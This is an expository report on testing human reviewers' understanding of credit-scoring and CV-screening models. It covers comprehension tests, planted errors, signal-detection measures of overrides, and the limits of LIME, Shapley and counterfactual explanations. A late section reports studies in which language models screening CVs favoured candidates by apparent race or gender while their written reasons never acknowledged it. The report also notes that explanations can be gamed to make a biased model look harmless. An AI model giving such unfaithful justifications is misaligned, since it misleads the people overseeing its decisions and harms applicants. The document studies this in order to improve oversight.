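A what-if question changes one thing about a case: "The bank declined an applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and one missed payment. Would it have approved the loan without the missed payment?" It would, because the risk falls to 23%. A harder question is how low the ratio would have to be if the missed payment stayed on the record (about 0.34). These questions test whether an analyst knows which way each input moves the score and roughly how far. The analyst needs to know this to explain a refusal to an applicant.

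A ranking question asks which inputs mattered most. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) used a credit model with six inputs and asked which two had the biggest impact on an applicant's score. A random pick would be right one time in 15, so guessing is less of a problem than with yes-or-no questions.

Deciding on the right answer can be harder, because the ranking of features can depend on what the applicant is compared with. In the scorecard, the applicant's debt ratio of 0.45 adds 1.8 to the log-odds and the missed payment adds 0.8, so the ratio contributes more. But if the average applicant has a ratio of 0.35 and 0.2 missed payments, then relative to that average the ratio adds only 0.4 and the missed payment adds 0.64, so the missed payment contributes more. Both rankings are correct, so a fair question has to state the comparison. With an ensemble of 500 trees,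 the answer key would itself be a feature attribution, and if the attribution was wrong, analysts would score well by repeating its mistakes.

Both kinds of question can also reveal whether people read too much into an explanation. Suppose a feature attribution shows that an applicant's short job history raised the predicted risk. It doesn't show what another year in the job would do, because in a tree ensemble the predicted risk could fall a lot, fall a little or even rise. Xuan and colleagues therefore offered "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer, and it was correct for six of their ten questions.

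A person who always chose that answer would have scored 60% overall without understanding anything. People who saw only a feature attribution scored 49%. Xuan and colleagues also reported scores for the two types of question separately, which is better because it distinguishes people who can read the chart from people who know its limits.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave the explanation on the screen. If it stays, some questions test only whether people can read it. *Learning from How Users Interpret* removed it before asking the questions, and notes that the results then reflect short-term memory as well as comprehension. For a bank, it makes more sense to leave the explanation up, since analysts have it in front of them when they decide.

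### Explaining the model back

A tester can also ask people to explain in their own words how the model decides who gets a loan, then mark their answers against a list of points. For the scorecard, an analyst might get half a point each for naming the debt ratio, naming missed payments, saying that both raise the risk, and mentioning the cut-off. Verheyden and colleagues used lists like this and, on some questions, took off half a point for false statements.

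Marking takes judgement, so two people should mark some of the same answers independently. Verheyden and colleagues did this for 10% of the responses and reported a weighted kappa of 0.73. Kappa measures agreement between markers after correcting for the agreement expected by chance, and forward simulation scores need the same kind of correction for predictions that are right by chance.

People can fake understanding more easily in multiple choice than in a written answer. Verheyden and colleagues asked people to pick the right definition of a fairness statistic and then explain it, with the multiple-choice options still in view. Of the 40 who picked the right definition before using the study's dashboard, 16 got no points for their explanation. But 11 of the 30 who had not picked it got full marks for theirs, so neither format is reliable alone.

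People who can predict a model's outputs cannot always describe its rule. Of the participants in Baer and colleagues' study who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 outputs, but only 12 of those 23 described the right rule. The other 11 may have found the rule hard to express, or they may have learned a shortcut that worked without knowing what the model used. Testing people on new cases where the shortcut fails would help to distinguish these explanations. A newer problem with written tests that people take on their own computers is that a chatbot can write the answer. Verheyden and colleagues logged when participants left the page and quickly came back, as a rough sign of this.

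### Planted errors

None of these tests shows whether a reviewer would notice a bad score. To find out, a tester can put deliberate mistakes into a batch of files. For example, one file might list a missed payment that the applicant's bank statements show was made on time. The reviewer goes through the batch, and the tester counts how many mistakes the reviewer catches. The tester must also count how many correct scores the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects every score will catch every mistake.

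*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, recommends repeating such checks over time and measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without the machine's help. A bank could do the same by planting false files in its live queue, provided it removed them before they affected a real applicant. However, planted errors are usually more frequent than real ones, and reviewers who expect them may be more watchful than usual.

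Planted errors can also help prove automation bias. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts reviewed student work alongside a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. Some were told that the score came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The study measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating. Both groups saw the same work and the same wrong scores, so any difference between them came from the label. When the score was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger among experts told it came from an AI. An employer could run the same comparison with CVs.

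However, a reviewer can catch an error without understanding the model. An analyst can find the false missed payment by reading bank statements, without knowing how much weight the model gives it. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the job-matching tool disadvantaged most, but participants' scores on the test of understanding did not predict who would succeed. The dashboard showed the worst-off groups at a glance. This may be enough for a bank if it is concerned only with visible errors. But a reviewer can't find a wrong weight this way, because it leaves nothing odd in any single file.

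*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) addresses part of this problem by counting "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer rejects a wrong output and identifies what was wrong with it. The overseers were language models, but the idea works equally well for people. An analyst who approves the parent on leave because the low income is temporary has found the model's mistake, whereas one who does so because the parent seemed pleasant in the interview is right only by luck.

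### Overrides and appropriate reliance

Measuring appropriate reliance takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. If an analyst reviews 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and overrides 8 of the wrong ones and 17 of the 180 right ones, the hit rate is 8/20 = 0.40 and the false-alarm rate is 17/180 ≈ 0.094.

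Sensitivity and response bias are terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a framework for human oversight because it separates the two, while an override rate combines them. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence. An analyst may override too little because the errors are hard to see, or because they see the errors and hesitate to act. Better information might help in the first case, while in the second the analyst may need a manager who doesn't punish overrides.

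The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Here d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.094) = −0.25 + 1.31, or about 1.06. Someone who can't tell right from wrong outputs at all has a d′ of 0. On the usual assumptions, a d′ of 1.06 means that if the analyst saw one right and one wrong output side by side, they would pick out the wrong one about 77% of the time.

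Response bias is calculated as c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which gives 0.78. A positive value means the analyst leans towards accepting outputs. If either rate is 0 or 1, z is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

So this analyst can detect errors, but if every decision is a yes or no, the review makes the results worse. The model alone was right in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. The analyst corrected 8 errors but introduced 17, which leaves 171 right decisions, or 85.5%.

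| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides at random (average) | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 80% |
| The analyst | 25 | 8 | 17 | 85.5% |
| Catches every error | 25 | 20 | 5 | 97.5% |

Three of these reviewers override 12.5% of the outputs, yet their results range from 80% to 97.5%, so an override rate alone can't show that a reviewer understands anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't really reviewing. With enough files, this comparison would expose a reviewer who approves everything. But the error rate in the example is 10%, close to the override rate, so even the reviewer who overrides at random would look careful. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary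 Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with a close reading of individual cases, which would at least show whether the reasons for the overrides made sense.

The analyst's skill also does not improve the decisions, because the model is right so often. With nine right outputs for every wrong one, an analyst has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to improve accuracy. This analyst is only about four times as likely. At the same two override rates, the analyst would improve accuracy only if the model were wrong more than about 19% of the time. If 60 of the 200 outputs were wrong, for example, accuracy would rise from 70% to about 75%.

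The analyst could try to override only the most obvious errors. On the usual assumptions, an analyst with a d′ of 1.06 would do best to override about two of the 200 outputs, which would raise accuracy from 90% to only about 90.2%. To improve much on a model this accurate, the analyst would have to get better at spotting errors.

These calculations treat all errors as equally bad, but a bank may not. The analyst's review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error mattered more than about twice as much as each new one. The figures are also imprecise, because with only 20 wrong outputs, an observed hit rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%.

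A tester can separate reliance on the model from independent agreement by having the reviewer decide twice. A recruiter reads a CV and records "invite" or "reject", then sees the match score and makes a final decision. If the recruiter switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a misleading score, the score probably caused the mistake. The first decisions also show how well the recruiter does alone. But recording a judgement first may make people think harder than they would at work, so the test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

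### Other conditions for effective review

A reviewer can understand a model well and still be unable to do anything about its mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight is effective only if the person has epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. It includes understanding the model, but also knowing the applicant's circumstances and what an override would lead to. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference, which HIIG's front-desk employees lacked when the light was a clear red. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which becomes harder for an exhausted analyst.

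A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who is supposed to prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Paperwork can have a similar effect, since someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful score stand.

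According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for the result only if they have the first three of these. This view supports Green's complaint about scapegoats.

Low override rates can have many causes besides poor comprehension. If analysts pass a comprehension test in a quiet room but miss errors at their desks, the cause may be time pressure or fear of their manager. A better explanation on the screen won't fix either problem, and it won't help analysts who have no power to change the score.

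The four conditions come from a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and they depend on vague words such as "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness on the grounds that different jobs need different amounts of knowledge, but it means a bank can't use the conditions as a checklist. The analyst with 25 overrides had authority and presumably good intentions, and might have seemed to know enough if nobody had checked the results.

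Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to do this, each more demanding than the last. First, the person can take over where the system reaches its limits, as German analysts do with yellow files. Second, the person can detect errors and decide whether to override them. Third, the person and the system can work together and outperform either one alone. The analyst in the example does some of the second but not the third, because the model was more accurate without help.

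### When nobody knows the right answer

All the override calculations assume that somebody knows which 20 outputs were wrong. Outside an experiment this is rarely true.

In lending, whether an output is wrong depends on the standard used. The model gave one applicant a 40% risk of default, and the bank declined the loan. If that figure is accurate, six in ten such applicants would have repaid. Judged by what would have happened, the bank was wrong to decline those six, even though the model's estimate was accurate and no analyst could have identified them from the same data. Judged by the information in the file, an output is wrong if it rests on a mistake, such as a recorded missed payment that never happened, even if the borrower later defaults. The second standard is fairer to reviewers because they can at least find such mistakes, but it ignores errors in the model's weights, which also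 harm applicants.

A bank that judges an analyst's overrides by repayment sees only part of the evidence, because it learns whether applicants repay only when they get the loan. Suppose the model recommends refusing 50 of 200 applicants, and the analyst approves 10 of those 50. If 9 of the 10 repay, the overrides look good, but the record doesn't show how many of the other 40 would have repaid too. An analyst who overrides the model's approvals and turns away good borrowers may also look prudent, because refused loans can't default.

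A bank could partly remedy this by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on many of them. It could also look for loans that refused applicants took out elsewhere, though those loans may have had different terms and some applicants will have none. Researchers can use old loans with known outcomes, but this leaves out everyone the original lender turned down.

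In hiring, the employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed, and often has only a manager's opinion of those it hired. Castleman and colleagues' pairs of CVs avoid this problem because each pair is designed so that one candidate is better. But the pairs cover only easy comparisons, whereas recruiters mostly have to choose between candidates with different strengths.

Unfairness is harder still, because people disagree about what it is. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone who applies signal detection to unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. Verheyden and colleagues cite more than fifty fairness metrics, many of them incompatible with each other.

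Suppose a hiring tool treats men and women with the same experience identically, and it recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% threshold commonly used to flag possible discrimination. A recruiter then adds two women, which raises the ratio to 80%. These additions are two corrections if the employer's standard compares groups, but two mistakes if it compares similar individuals. Data cannot settle which standard the employer should choose, yet the recruiter's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on that choice.

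Experimenters can avoid some of this by building unfairness into the data. Verheyden and colleagues created artificial job seekers and gave the women fewer skills on average, so they knew which groups the tool would disadvantage. Tests like this can show whether people find a bias that the experimenter has defined, but not whether they would recognise unfairness in a real applicant pool, where nobody has defined it.

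### Reading the measures together

A single measure usually has several possible explanations, and a second one can rule some of them out.

| Result | What it probably means | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rating, low test score | The explanation feels familiar or clear, but the person has misunderstood it | Which questions they got wrong, and whether they noticed |
| Low self-rating, high test score | The person is cautious and may defer to the model more than necessary | Whether they override errors that they can identify |
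| 80% of outputs predicted, but a corrected score near zero | The person is guessing the more common output | Predictions on equal numbers of approvals and refusals |
| Good predictions, wrong description of the rule | The person has learned a shortcut, or can't put the rule into words | Cases where the shortcut and the model disagree |
| High test score, few planted errors caught | The person knows how the model works but not where it fails, or lacks time or authority | The same files without time pressure |
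| Low test score, many planted errors caught | The errors were visible in the file, or the person knows the subject well | Errors that only someone who understands the model could find |
| Override rate close to the model's error rate, d′ near zero | The overrides are close to random | The reasons the person gave for each override |
| d′ clearly above zero, but accuracy falls after review | The person can detect some errors but overrides too many right outputs for such an accurate model | Whether the corrected errors matter more than the new ones |
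| No overrides at all | The person isn't reviewing, can't change the score, or had no errors to find | Planted errors, and whether the system accepts an override |

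## Formal results and technical tests of explanations

A reviewer can fully understand an explanation and still be wrong about the model, because the explanation may be incomplete or false. Even with unlimited time, a reviewer can learn no more about a score than the explanation contains. Explanations of tree ensembles usually come from LIME, Shapley values or counterfactuals. Language models that screen CVs generate written reasons for their scores, and the main doubt is whether those reasons influenced the scores.

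### Three ways to explain a score

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. Suppose a tree ensemble gives an applicant a 40% risk of default. The LIME software makes hundreds or thousands of altered copies of the application, some with a little more debt and some with one missed payment fewer, and runs each copy through the ensemble. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real application most heavily. In symbols, it looks for the formula g that minimises

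Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the ensemble's output for an altered copy z, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the real application, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. The reviewer sees the weights in g, usually as a bar chart.

The copies are partly random, so two runs on the same application can produce different charts. Pratama and Tseng (2026) note this known weakness in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. Making more copies reduces the noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used 5,000 copies for each explanation.

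The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In a credit model, it gives each input a share of the gap between one applicant's predicted risk and the average risk. In an invented example, a tree ensemble with two inputs scores an applicant who has a high debt ratio and a missed payment. With neither input known, the expected risk of default is the average over all applicants, 20%. It is 30% with only the debt ratio known, 35% with only the missed payment known, and 60% with both.

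How much each input adds depends on which comes first, so the method tries every order and takes the average.

| Order | Debt ratio adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 10 points | 30 points |
| Missed payment first | 25 points | 15 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17.5 points | 22.5 points |

For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

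The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is how much adding input i to S changes that expected output. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½.

The two values add up to the 40 points that separate this applicant from the average. In this model a missed payment adds 15 points alone and 30 beside a high debt ratio, but an analyst who sees the values on a chart could easily assume that it always adds 22.5. Suppose the credit bureau withdraws the entry about the missed payment, so that only the debt ratio is known. The expected risk is then 30%, just low enough for approval at the bank's 30% cut-off. The analyst, however, subtracts 22.5 from 60, gets 37.5% and expects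 the bank to decline the loan. If the bureau instead confirmed a clean record, the risk would probably be below 30%, because that figure averages over people with and without missed payments.

The analyst would overestimate the risk by the same amount for someone with a missed payment and unknown debts, predicting 42.5% instead of the correct 35%, because 15 of the 40 points arise only when both problems occur together. The method splits those 15 points equally between the two inputs, and the chart doesn't show this.

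Exact calculation quickly becomes slow as the number of inputs grows. Pratama and Tseng's credit model has 17 inputs, which can be known or unknown in 131,072 combinations. Software therefore estimates the values, and the most common package is SHAP. One version, KernelSHAP, fills in each "unknown" input with values from a background set of other people, according to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Some of the resulting combinations describe applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, but the model's output for them still affects the explanation. A company can exploit such cases to make the LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased model look harmless.

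Software finds a counterfactual explanation by trying changes to the application, rerunning the model on each, and keeping the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval. For the scorecard applicant from the earlier sections, either removing the missed payment or cutting the debt ratio by about 11 percentage points would be enough. A designer has to decide how to compare these two changes before the software can pick the smaller one. The designer should also rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

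Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed application. But a counterfactual covers only one change for one person. An analyst who reads that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had not missed a payment does not learn how the model treats two missed payments from someone with few debts.

The three results can look different even for the scorecard, a formula that anyone can calculate by hand. The Shapley values here compare the applicant with the average applicant from the previous section.

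| Method | Result for the applicant, in log-odds where it is a number | Mistake a reader could make |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 per unit of debt ratio, 0.8 per missed payment | Thinking the debt ratio did five times as much damage |
| Shapley values | Debt ratio +0.4, missed payment +0.64 | Thinking every missed payment adds 0.64 |
| Counterfactual | Approved without the missed payment, or with a ratio below 0.34 | Thinking the other input was fine |

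### When a correct explanation points to the wrong entry

Effects that arise only when factors combine can mislead a reviewer about which entry to check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in refusal letters. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to split the difference in log-odds among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

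In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit lines together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything on its own. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a letter with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use would remove the full 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that figure is a clerical error, neither the applicant nor a loan officer who relies on the letter has any reason to check it.

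Ranking the factors by what each correction would achieve does not always work. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither problem would matter in this ranking.

Lenders also have to choose the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their procedure with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for an applicant who only just qualified, because a refusal letter is supposed to explain why the person refused did not. The official interpretation of Regulation B, the US rule on these letters, allows a comparison with either applicants at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants. Two lenders could therefore use the same model on the same file, follow the rules and give different reasons.

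Technical tests can disagree about whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a missed payment and an old default would each be enough for a refusal, and the explanation names only the missed payment. The explanation passes a common test that keeps the named input, removes the rest and checks whether the model still refuses. It fails another test that removes the named input and checks whether the refusal goes away, because the old default is still there. Shanklin and colleagues proved that common tests of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A vendor's claim that its explanations are faithful therefore means little unless the vendor names the test.

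### What an attribution cannot reveal

Reviewers often want to know whether changing an input would raise or lower a score, and feature attributions are bad at showing this. Suppose a model has one input, the debt ratio. The average predicted risk is 20%, and one applicant's is 30%. Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the two, so the debt ratio gets 10 percentage points. It gets 10 points whether a little more debt would raise this applicant's risk or lower it, because the calculation uses only the applicant's own risk and the average.

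Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, each input gets the attribution it would get in a model of its own. Shapley values have both properties.

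Suppose someone sees only the attributions and has a rule for deciding whether the output rises or falls with the debt ratio near this applicant. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what random guessing achieves. If the rule recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time, there are falling models that it recognises at most 20% of the time. The proof takes any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant and constructs a model that has both, by bending the model's curve somewhere far from the applicant.

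This is a worst case, and attributions might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used the attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. Guesses based on SHAP were close to random in almost all the experiments. LIME, which looks only at inputs similar to the applicant's, sometimes did much better on tables of numbers like those that banks use, but it failed in other cases.

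The theorem applies only to highly flexible models, such as neural networks, and not to linear models such as the scorecard. A lender can also build a more complex model so that more debt never lowers the predicted risk, and then nobody has to guess the direction of the effect. But its size would still be uncertain, as in the invented example of a missed payment that was worth 15 or 30 points.

A more direct test is to run the model again with changed inputs. A loan officer who wonders what a lower debt ratio would do can enter the lower ratio and look at the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing over attributions. Testing one change for one applicant takes a single run, but broader questions can take many. In their example, it took about 20,000 runs to establish with over 90% sensitivity whether a smooth model responds to small changes in any of ten inputs.

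### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had made refusal more or less likely.

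Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between explanation methods in six ways, including whether two methods select the same top inputs, rank them in the same order and assign them the same direction of effect. They applied six explanation methods to data on criminal defendants with seven inputs and to the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, possibly because there are more ways to rank 20 inputs than seven. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. For the neural network on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders.

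Pratama and Tseng found milder disagreement between SHAP and LIME in a dataset of 32,581 consumer loans. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43, too weak to rule out chance agreement. A reviewer could put some trust in the list of inputs but not in which one ranked first.

Pratama and Tseng also see a warning sign in the fact that income raised the predicted risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the other half. This seems less worrying. Attributions compare each person with an average, so one would expect income to raise the predicted risk for people who earn less than most and lower it for people who earn more.

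Some of the disagreement between methods is also harmless. For the scorecard applicant, LIME ranks the debt ratio first and Shapley values rank the missed payment first, and each ranking is correct for what its method measures. But few people, even specialists, distinguish between these meanings. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A loan officer wouldn't face this dilemma, because the bank's software normally shows only one explanation.

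Explanations are also more stable for some models than for others. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations for several types of tree ensemble, with higher scores for more stable explanations. On the German Credit dataset, the explanations scored 0.79 for random forests and 0.64 for LightGBM. On data about employees leaving their jobs, they scored 0.75 and 0.52.

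### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Banks usually choose one model from many that would have done about as well. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that are about equally accurate at a task, and notes that they can differ a lot in how fair or simple they are. They can also produce different reasons for a decision.

This happens most easily when two inputs carry similar information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which tend to move together in lending data. Training a tree ensemble involves some random choices, and the explanation attributes most of the prediction to whichever of the two inputs the early trees happen to use. If the bank retrains the model on the same data with different random choices, the other input can rank higher.

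Caraker and colleagues proved that with correlated inputs no ranking of importance can have all three of the following properties:

- faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model in question uses;
- stable, meaning that it stays the same when the bank retrains the model;
- complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order.

In the proof, some good models rely more on income and others more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking therefore has to put income first for some models and the debt ratio first for others, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this is to declare a tie, but then the ranking isn't complete.

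For tree ensembles trained one tree at a time, the paper's formula for the ratio of credit between the favoured input and an equally useful one is 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. At a correlation of 0.8, the favoured input gets about 2.8 times as much credit, although a correction based on the paper's experiments lowers this somewhat. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed. When attributions were averaged over 25 or more retrained models, the order changed less than 1% of the time, but this averaging ranks equally useful inputs as tied.

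The result concerns the importance of inputs across all applicants, not the reasons for a single score, and the order of two inputs is random only when they are equally useful. Each explanation is still correct for the model it describes, so an analyst can get a true answer about why this model gave this score. But it would be a mistake to conclude from that answer that income matters more than debt for whether people repay. An applicant who reads "insufficient income" in a refusal letter could make the same mistake, not knowing that the letter might have listed debts if the bank had trained its model on a different day.

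### The case for readable models

Pratama and Tseng summarise the view of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who concludes from such problems that high-stakes decisions should use models people can interpret directly, without a separate explanation. A readable model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful to the model.

In 2018 the US scoring company FICO invited researchers to build explainable models from its data on home equity credit lines, which later work such as *ElliCE* (2026) still cites. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead of a complex one explained afterwards, and reported that it was about as accurate as neural networks. This is less surprising given the size of the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate. If there are a great many of them, some may well be simple.

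The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Pratama and Tseng's results suggest that the last gains from complexity are small, although they write that tree ensembles beat logistic regression by enough that lenders don't want to give them up. They combined four tree ensembles and a neural network into one system. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, was 0.954, 0.014 higher than the best single model's. At the chosen cut-off, the system caught only six more of 1,422 defaults than an ordinary random forest and cut the cost of errors by less than 2%.

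That comparison doesn't settle the argument because nobody can read either model. The data also include the lender's own loan grade and interest rate, which already reflect a judgment of the risk. The study of Lending Club loans from the first section is more relevant because it found that readable models with ten inputs performed about as well as a large tree ensemble. On this evidence, a bank that wants an unreadable model should have to show how many loans it would get right that a readable one gets wrong.

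Reviewers can draw wrong conclusions even from a readable model. Lasso, a common way to produce short formulas, tends to keep one of two correlated inputs and give the other little or no weight. Caraker and colleagues include Lasso in their theorem, and its bias towards the input it keeps is the most extreme of any model they analyse. An analyst with such a formula knows exactly how the bank calculated the score but could wrongly infer that the missing input has no bearing on repayment.

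### Reasons written by language models

A readable formula is harder to find when the input is the free text of a CV. Language models can describe their assessment in ordinary sentences, which recruiters find easier to read than a bar chart, but these descriptions may not be true.

In lending, some researchers use language models only to turn attributions into a paragraph. A conventional model produces the score, and SHAP or LIME produces the attributions. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four most important factors for each applicant, each with a plus or minus sign, and instructed it to explain them in two or three sentences. In a case they audited, it described three of the factors as raising the risk, although the attributions showed them lowering it.

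This is one case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger model would probably copy the signs more reliably. Software can easily catch the error by comparing every direction in the paragraph with the sign the model received, but an analyst who saw only the paragraph could not have noticed it. Pratama and Tseng recommend running such a check after the text is written, since careful instructions beforehand did not prevent the mistake.

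When the language model itself judges the applicant, researchers have no list of attributions to check its written explanation against. They can still change one detail in a CV, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the written reasons mention that detail. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with real CVs from the IT sector. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked several models whether to invite the person to an interview.

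The models treated the groups almost equally when given simple instructions that included a warning against bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race or gender.

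The clearest test used Claude Sonnet 4, which invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often in one scenario. Karvonen and Marks read the model's reasoning for the 63 CVs on which the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no acknowledgement of that influence in any of them. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, since language models can respond differently to the same input, but chance doesn't explain a consistent gap of that size. They also found and neutralised the internal signals that correspond to race and gender in several open models. The gap in those models then mostly disappeared, which is good evidence that the signals had produced it.

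Removing names would not have been enough, because the models also treated anonymous CVs differently when the candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college. Inspecting the written reasoning did not reveal this either. Karvonen and Marks suggest that screening a CV is so easy for these models that they can reach a decision without written reasoning, so the text can be any plausible justification. The text might be more faithful on a harder task, where the model needs the written steps to reach its answer.

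Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. In one scenario, three models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they had to reason first. The gap returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10%. An employer that tests a tool with explanations switched off may therefore get results that don't hold when they are switched on.

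In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested more cues on more CVs. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had identical work history, education and skills but differed in names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Five older or smaller models then estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average.

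The recommendations used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness when describing the female versions, mostly because they repeated phrases from the CVs. Keita and colleagues requested the salary and the recommendation separately, so the model's input for the recommendation did not include the salary estimate. They point out that a text produced this way does not record how the model reached its answer. A recruitment tool that requests a score and a summary separately would have the same flaw, and a recruiter who saw them side by side would naturally read the summary as the reason for the score.

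The two studies also found advantages for opposite genders, but they don't contradict each other because they used different models, tasks and prompts. A recruiter who had read that language models favour women would have been wrong about the salaries, so such general knowledge is a poor substitute for testing the tool the employer uses.

Besides the unequal pairs described earlier, Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of CVs that described the same qualifications in different words, and let them choose neither candidate. The models did not reliably take that option. When a model picks one of two equally qualified people, an explanation based on their qualifications cannot give the real reason for the choice, however sensible it sounds.

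### Identical CVs with different scores

Privacy International's tests, published in July 2026, point to the same problem in commercial tools. Talenteria gave different scores to ten identical copies of a legal officer candidate's CV. Nothing it wrote about the candidate's experience could explain the differences, because the experience was the same in every copy. The written summaries also varied from copy to copy.

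Other roles and features showed the same pattern. Copies of a technologist's CV scored from 1.9 to 3.3 on Talenteria. On Manatal, eight of ten copies matched at 28% and two got other scores, but a CV written by ChatGPT scored both 55% and 78%. Scores on Talenteria varied even when Privacy International sent all ten copies to a single vacancy. The automatic sorting put two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 in the "Reject" folder but not others with the same score, perhaps because of a technical fault.

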